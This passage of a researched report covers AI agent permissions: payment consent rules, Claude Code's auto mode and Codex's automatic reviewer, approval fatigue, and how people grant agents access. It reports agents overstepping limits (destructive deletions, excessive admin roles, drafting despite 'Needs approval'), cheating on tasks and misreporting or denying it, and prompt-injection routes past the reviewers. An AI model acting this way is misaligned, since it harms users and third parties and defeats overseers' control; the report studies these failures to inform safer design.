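By August 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing a new open-banking proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The CFPB was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

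Fees for account data matter for agents because an assistant may check an account many times a day. High fees could drive developers back to using customers' passwords. But even a generous rule would mostly secure access to data, since Section 1033 doesn't require banks to carry out an agent's payments.

Customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a clearer right to let an outside service use their payment accounts. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the matching UK regulations, banks must let licensed companies read these accounts or start payments from them with the customer's explicit consent. Banks can refuse access for objective reasons such as suspected fraud, but not simply because they object to outside services. An AI developer can get a licence or work through a company that has one. The right covers payment accounts, so it may not include a customer's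 mortgage or investments.

European rules also make it harder for an agent to pay without the user. For most online payments, the bank must check two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. This works well if the user approves the final basket. But if the user sets a $120 limit on Monday and the agent picks a shop on Wednesday, neither the exact amount nor the payee is known when the user approves.

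The user can get around this by returning to approve the final payment, or by signing an agreement in advance that lets a shop collect the money later. If the agreement doesn't specify the exact amount and the charge is more than the user could reasonably have expected, they can ask for a refund within eight weeks. A charge of $119 would be unlikely to qualify if the user had set a $120 limit.

European customers generally get unauthorised payments refunded by the end of the next business day. They may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, if someone used a lost or stolen card or login. They can lose the full amount if they were grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent counts as gross negligence.

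Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme was designed for deceived people, and it isn't clear how it would apply if only the agent was deceived. For the shoes in the wrong size, the most useful protection is the right to return them. Online shoppers in the EU and the UK can usually return goods within 14 days without giving a reason, even if every payment check passed.

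## Who approves each action

Payment rules give great weight to a user's approval of a purchase. Most of an agent's actions are smaller, such as running a command or deleting a file, and a long programming task can involve hundreds of them. Current products offer four ways to decide whether each action may go ahead.

| Way of approving | Who decides, and when | In Claude Code | In Codex | Main weakness |
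|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person each time | The user, just before the action | Manual mode | Approval prompts | People stop reading |
| A standing rule | The user or an administrator, in advance | "Don't ask again" and similar rules | Rules that allow commands with a certain beginning | The rule covers cases nobody thought of |
| An automatic reviewer | A second model, just before the action | Auto mode | Auto-review | The reviewer misjudges what the user agreed to |
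| No check | Nobody | Bypass mode | Full Access mode | Nothing stops a bad action |

Claude Code users can forbid specific actions and turn the other checks off. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the rules forbidding those actions still apply.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. After too many prompts, people tend to click "approve" out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks off.

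Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% figure doesn't prove that people are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because it is dangerous.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with "python". Since an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection that prompts provide. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, including one settings file that let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off.

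An approval prompt may also leave out what people want to know. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. People often can't tell either from the text of a command.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle way between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic describes what happens to each tool call:

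1. **Fixed rules.** The software allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also follows the user's own rules, but suspends very broad ones, such as a rule allowing every Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These go ahead without review, because programmers can usually inspect and undo them.
3. **The fast filter.** Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model. It gives a one-word verdict, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
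4. **The slower second stage.** If the filter flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons before deciding.
5. **After a block.** Claude receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software hides the agent's messages, because the agent might write something like "the user implicitly approved this earlier" and talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides the results of tool calls, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. If an agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can refuse without reading the page that contained the instructions.

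A separate scan checks tool results for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, divert the agent from its task, and make it request an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that is not shown the attack.

Hiding tool results makes some actions harder for the reviewer to judge. If the agent issues a command to cancel job 4127, the reviewer can't see the list that showed whose job that was. But the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when Anthropic showed it everything. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, though it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

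When one agent delegates a task to another, a reviewer watching only the second agent would mistake that task for the user's own request. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

### What the March results mean for 10,000 actions

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones.

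In 10,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless, the reviewer would wrongly block about 40. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked about 850, so the second stage removes most false alarms. The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how often agents attempt them, which Anthropic didn't report. If 10 of the 10,000 were overeager, the reviewer would stop about eight and miss about two, and five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If 100 were overeager, it would stop 83 and miss 17.

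A missed action is more serious than a false alarm. It could delete a company's database, whereas Claude usually finds another way to do the task after a false alarm.

The 17% figure is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

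In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

### Codex's automatic review

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer for Codex in April 2026. It relies more heavily on the sandbox, and only reviews actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues give a breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

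- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of these refusals, and stopped to ask the user after three.

Without the reviewer, the user would have received 720 prompts. The reviewer approved 99% of what it saw, an even higher rate than Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented examples of overeager behaviour. Those examples may have been easier or harder than Anthropic's 52 real cases, so the results don't show which reviewer is better.

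The Codex reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This makes it easier to tell whose job the agent is about to cancel, but it also exposes the reviewer to planted text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

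Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### People and the reviewer compared

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study comparing auto mode with human approval. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command would not run, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured.

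The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the reviewer had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Reviewer stopped it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
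| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer stopped, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands the reviewer missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

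People also became less vigilant. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline is much more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. An engineer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the reviewer to judge than a vague request, and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. The gap is still very large. Even if engineers working on their own systems caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would catch just over half.

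Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Based on a model's grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

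### Deliberate attacks

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the second set are better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the first.

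Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even with the checks off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so the models' own resistance accounts for almost all of this result. The reviewer mattered more in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

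This comparison of the two products is incomplete. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He described an attack that he couldn't see auto mode stopping. In it, a software project's instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program steals the user's data. Running such a program is ordinary in programming, so a reviewer given only the command has little reason to block it.

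### How the defaults changed

Users originally had to turn on auto mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users who had already chosen a different default kept their choice. Companies on Enterprise plans and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. However, sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

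In March, Anthropic intended auto mode for people who skipped the checks and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. The August change also applied to people who approved actions carefully but had never chosen a default. If most users behave like the testers, the change makes them safer. Careful users may be worse off unless they switch back. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

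On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Less evidence supports this change, because the published data concern Claude Code. Office work also involves more irreversible actions, such as sending a message.

Some programmers already apply stricter approval rules to messages than to other actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

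OpenAI was slower to change its default. In May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still had approval prompts going to the user unless they chose Auto-review.

### What counts as consent to "clean up my branches"

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

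Anthropic's instructions to the reviewer are strict. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. That may seem too cautious, since cleaning up branches nearly always means deleting some. But the request leaves open which ones:

| Proposed action | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|
| List the branches and mark those that look finished | Yes, because nothing changes |
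| Delete the user's local copies of finished branches | Probably, because this is the ordinary meaning and the work exists elsewhere |
| Delete the user's unfinished local branches | No, because they may be the only copies |
| Delete the user's branches on the shared server | Unclear, because colleagues may be using them |
| Delete a colleague's branches | No, because of the word "my" |

Read literally, Anthropic's rule would also block the second action. An extra question takes the user a few seconds to answer, which is worthwhile if the reviewer can't see which branches are finished.

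In practice, agents often don't ask for approval. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that programming agents given vague instructions for running software systems crossed at least one boundary in 56–68% of runs. The agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would do widespread damage.

The reviewers approve many of these guesses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, including some to clean up branches. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because agents made more than a third of all changes by editing project files, which skips review. When the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, agents edited the records of those files instead. But the reviewer also missed 70% of the actions that went too far among those it did see. Ji and colleagues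 point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests in their study were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' reviewers approved 54–93% of the out-of-scope actions while the agents worked. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the user's request nor any tool result contained the rule that the action broke. For instance, the answer key required the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't mentioned this.

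It is debatable whether these approvals count as the reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers couldn't apply a rule nobody had given them, but under Anthropic's standard, they shouldn't have treated silence as consent.

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% without the limits, 8% with them | 42% without, 2% with |
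| Codex | 92% without, 20–26% with | 10% without, 3% with |
| Qwen Code | 80% without, 20% with | 29% without, 2% with |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error. It also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. In the branch example, the user could write "delete only local branches that belong to me, and leave the protected ones". The word "my" isn't enough by itself, because on requests covering a range of items, agents went too far about as often with it as without it.

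The researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, so they included every limit. Real users will forget some, and the experiment doesn't show how well the sentences work when limits are missing.

Stronger reviewers did not make up for a lack of clear limits. They didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, but only because Opus refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

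The experiment also found that, once the user had stated the limits, showing tool results to the reviewer cut misses from 9% to 2% in a test of nine models. The difference was greatest for commands that cancel a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. These tests didn't include planted instructions, so they don't measure how well hiding the results protects against them.

Developers could avoid some of this trade-off by having ordinary software look up selected facts for the reviewer. Anthropic now does this in one case, giving the reviewer the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

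A reviewer may approve an action even when it recognises that the user hasn't consented. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. That may be reasonable for a temporary file, but it means the reviewer treats a user's explicit "only mine" as one consideration among several.

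### Standing rules that still ask

Users could consent in advance by setting standing rules, which could reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

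The group with standing rules blocked 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who approved everything and 54% for those with a reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw.

Yan's data don't show why people in the rules group approved so many prompts. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" for an action didn't see its prompt, so more permissive participants answered it. But this can't explain much of the difference for the lounge pass, because nearly everyone in the rules group saw that prompt. Of those who did, 61% approved it, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. The gap between standing rules and the automatic reviewer is less certain because it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple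 comparisons.

The reviewer had flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people approved 46% of them. A product that refers a suspicious action to its user may therefore offer much less protection than one that blocks it.

People in this study did far better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The simulated day was short and its prompts described each action in plain language, which suggests that the number and wording of prompts matter a great deal.

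### Inferred and lingering permissions

The survey by Michael and Roesner, published in July 2026, compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. The proposals mostly pursue three aims:

- asking little of the user
- stating permissions in a precise, formal way
- enforcing them with ordinary software, which gives predictable results

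None of the 21 fully achieves all three. For example, a person can easily write "don't share anything private", but software can't enforce that until something translates it into exact rules, and a model doing the translation can get it wrong.

The commercial agents tended either to ask users about nearly everything or to rely on a model's judgement. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. The agents that relied on a model gave users little control over its judgement, though Codex let them turn its reviewer on or off for a whole session, not for individual tools.

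Claude's chatbot did not keep the two approaches clearly separate. Users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude's reply was that it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

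Claude may have been right that the user wanted a draft, and an unsent draft does little harm. But a user who selects "Needs approval" has already chosen how to give consent. If the product can infer consent from a request, the setting no longer guarantees that the user will be asked, and the user couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool. The browser's log is better evidence of what happened than Claude's explanation.

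Users could believe they had withdrawn Cowork's access to a folder, because its on-screen warning suggested that starting a new task would end that access. The access returned as soon as they reopened an old session.

The proposed systems are often worse in this respect. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn rules from the user's past decisions but provide no way to undo those rules, so an approval given while tired could become a lasting permission.

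A user can delete a permission and wrongly believe that the agent has lost access. In *AC4A* (2026), one of the systems in the survey, permissions can overlap. If a user lets an agent read October's appointments and later grants access to the whole year, deleting the October permission changes nothing, because the broader permission still covers October. The software could prevent this misunderstanding by showing what the agent can still reach after each deletion.

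### Comparing permission designs

Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages someone's email and receives a request for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and the message may not reveal which. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, because the missing fact may not be written down anywhere.

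Janus is a system for testing different ways of involving users in such decisions. The researchers built six permission assistants and tried them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help with decisions could reduce users' mental effort. But fatigue affected how well the designs worked, and none of the six performed best in every case.

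One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes from the tests that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For example, if the user agrees to send details of a family reunion to a cousin, the assistant might adopt the rule "share family plans with relatives" and also send them to someone the user deliberately did not invite.

Researchers can use simulated users to compare many designs under the same conditions, but these users get tired only as programmed. The results are therefore better evidence that fatigue can change which design works best than evidence of which design a particular group should use.

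## Why access has widened

Every approval prompt costs someone time, and an agent without the right access leaves work undone. People who want agents to have more access usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An agent is more useful if it can reach more and stop less often.
2. Models have become reliable enough to work for long periods without supervision.
3. People will give agents access whatever the rules are, so a managed route is safer than a ban.
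4. Developers who restrict their agents lose users to developers who don't.

### How much more useful?

An AI assistant needs access to do some tasks, such as finding an electricity bill in a user's mailbox. Missing access also holds up agents that already have a lot of it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code needed credentials or some other access in about 12% of the cases where it stopped on its own, and needed approval in another 11%.

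The amount of extra work people get done is much harder to measure. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, among companies and teams that had adopted auto mode, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it didn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared people who had chosen auto mode with people who hadn't, the gap may only show that the keenest programmers choose it. Splitting the same work into smaller changes would also raise the count. Any gain from auto mode would come from fewer interruptions, since it doesn't let Claude reach anything new.

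Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but removing prompts would lengthen that time even if the extra work were worthless. An example from the self-driving company Nuro is more persuasive, although Anthropic chose which customers to feature. A Nuro engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. In manual mode, the agent would have stopped at the first prompt, with nobody awake to answer.

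METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

The same access also determines how much damage a mistake can do. The programmer Steve Yegge, quoted in Willison (2025), liked giving agents more permissions to see how productive they could get. One of them got access to his live cloud systems, wiped a database password and locked the network. At Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Another agent, which had to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. Auto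 mode stopped both, but an agent with access to only one project could have done far less damage.

### Reliable at what?

METR uses "time horizons" to measure what AI agents can do. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to an agent. The agent's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

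This is very fast progress, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for 27 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the number measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. Someone leaving an agent alone with their email would want reliability closer to 99% than 50%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

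The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

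A harsher criticism is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google and requires 80% success instead of 50%. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Staff may have set the models some impossible tasks, which would lower these figures. Naam's claim that benchmarks overstate the horizon more than a hundredfold is also shaky, because the benchmark figure is an estimate converted from another index. Still, the missing context and vague goals of real work probably shorten the horizon a good deal.

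*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's finding that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up has been mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. So evidence that an agent can work on code unsupervised doesn't easily extend to answering email, where no test shows that a reply was a bad idea.

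Time horizons also don't measure how an agent behaves during a task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system and crossing boundaries to reach the goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

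InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. The rates vary too much to say that models in general, or even one company's models, have become reliable enough for wider access. A permission that is reasonable for one model may be reckless for a cheaper model that replaces it.

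These rates probably overstate everyday cheating, because a scenario can only measure cheating if it offers a way to cheat. But the low scores aren't conclusive either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### How small failure rates add up

Even a very reliable agent becomes likely to do harm if it takes enough actions. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that *n* actions are all harmless is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The right-hand column shows this chance with a reviewer that stops 83% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions in March.

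| Number of actions | Chance of at least one harmful action | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 16% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

Ten thousand actions is not many, since fifty employees whose agents each take 200 actions a day reach that number in a day. The reviewer lowers the risk a lot, but the risk returns to its original level once agents take about six times as many actions.

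Most harmful actions can be undone. Anthropic's autonomy study found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If irreversible actions go wrong as often as others, then without the reviewer, the agent in the example would take one harmful and irreversible action in every 1.25 million. A developer with a million users would see such actions often, even though a single user may never see one.

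The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that agents' errors are independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents that work together can pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

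Clustering concentrates failures in fewer runs without changing their average number. If harmful actions come in batches of ten, a run of 10,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of containing any, but a run that does will contain about ten. Most users would see fewer failures than the table suggests, and a few would see many more.

It isn't clear what failure rate to use in such a calculation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the actions that went fine.

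### How trust grows with experience

Users mostly judge the risk from their own experience. Anthropic's autonomy study is the best evidence on how that experience changes what they allow. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, and uses records from Claude Code, which let the researchers follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' software, which covers more kinds of work but shows only one action at a time. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

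People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the tool run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user stops it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching Claude work and stepping in.

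Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

However, the figures on approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to find the setting to turn it off.

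The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. An interruption also helps only if it comes in time, which is unlikely with an email that takes a second to send.

A long run of good sessions is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Someone who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a disaster rate higher than about one session in 250. At that rate, the next 750 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The user's confidence may be reasonable for small mistakes, which they would have noticed by now, but they have almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster such as the deletion of the company's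 database.

### Would people do it anyway?

Many people have widened their agents' access without waiting for an official way to do it. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off the permission checks at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. The share with hand-written rules allowing some shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. Bank customers have similarly handed over their passwords.

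Nuro shows how a managed way to reduce approval prompts can help. Its engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions altogether. A ban on skipping would have left them with the same reason to get around the prompts. One engineer started building a substitute that let a small model approve routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, then dropped it when auto mode arrived.

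But a managed route also attracts people who would have obeyed the ban. Suppose that 10 in 100 bank customers give agents their passwords, and that an official connection would be five times safer. If only those 10 use it, the expected harm falls by 80%. If 50 customers use it, the harm is back to its old level, and above 50 it rises further. The extra users get something for the extra risk, so this may still be a good trade, but it can't be justified as a reduction in harm. The harm-reduction argument also supports only a route that is safer, with narrow credentials and limits, and doesn't justify simply removing the prompts.

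People deciding how much access to give an agent can also overlook the harm to others. The password Yegge lost was Yegge's own, but in Gray Swan's storage example a different team lost the file. Patients have no say in whether a hospital's agent may open their records. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," an engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck. The engineer checks each action by hand when working on live systems, and weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. This is sensible for someone who would suffer the consequences, but people who wouldn't will tend to grant too much access.

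### Do restrictive developers lose users?

The evidence on why access has widened is mostly indirect. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many people will accept weak protection in return for an agent with few limits on what it can do. Competition can also make safety checks cheaper. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode's reviewer uses, which removed one reason to turn the checks off.

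Companies that buy agents often want restrictions, though. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, even in auto mode. Garner Health's platform manager says that letting all employees build their own workflows without monitoring "would be very dangerous". Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's may strengthen this kind of demand by showing buyers which agents cheat less.

Where developers lose users by restricting access, that loss explains why access widens but doesn't show that it should. Each developer might prefer tighter limits but loosen its own for fear that rivals will loosen theirs. They could all end up taking more risk than any of them would have chosen alone.

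Competition also makes access hard to take back. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Garner Health has built a standard way of developing software that its platform manager says is "really only possible because of auto mode". Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw internet access from their own tests within weeks because they ran the tests. Withdrawing access that customers have built their work around would be much more expensive, and those customers could move to a competitor.

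### The case against full autonomy

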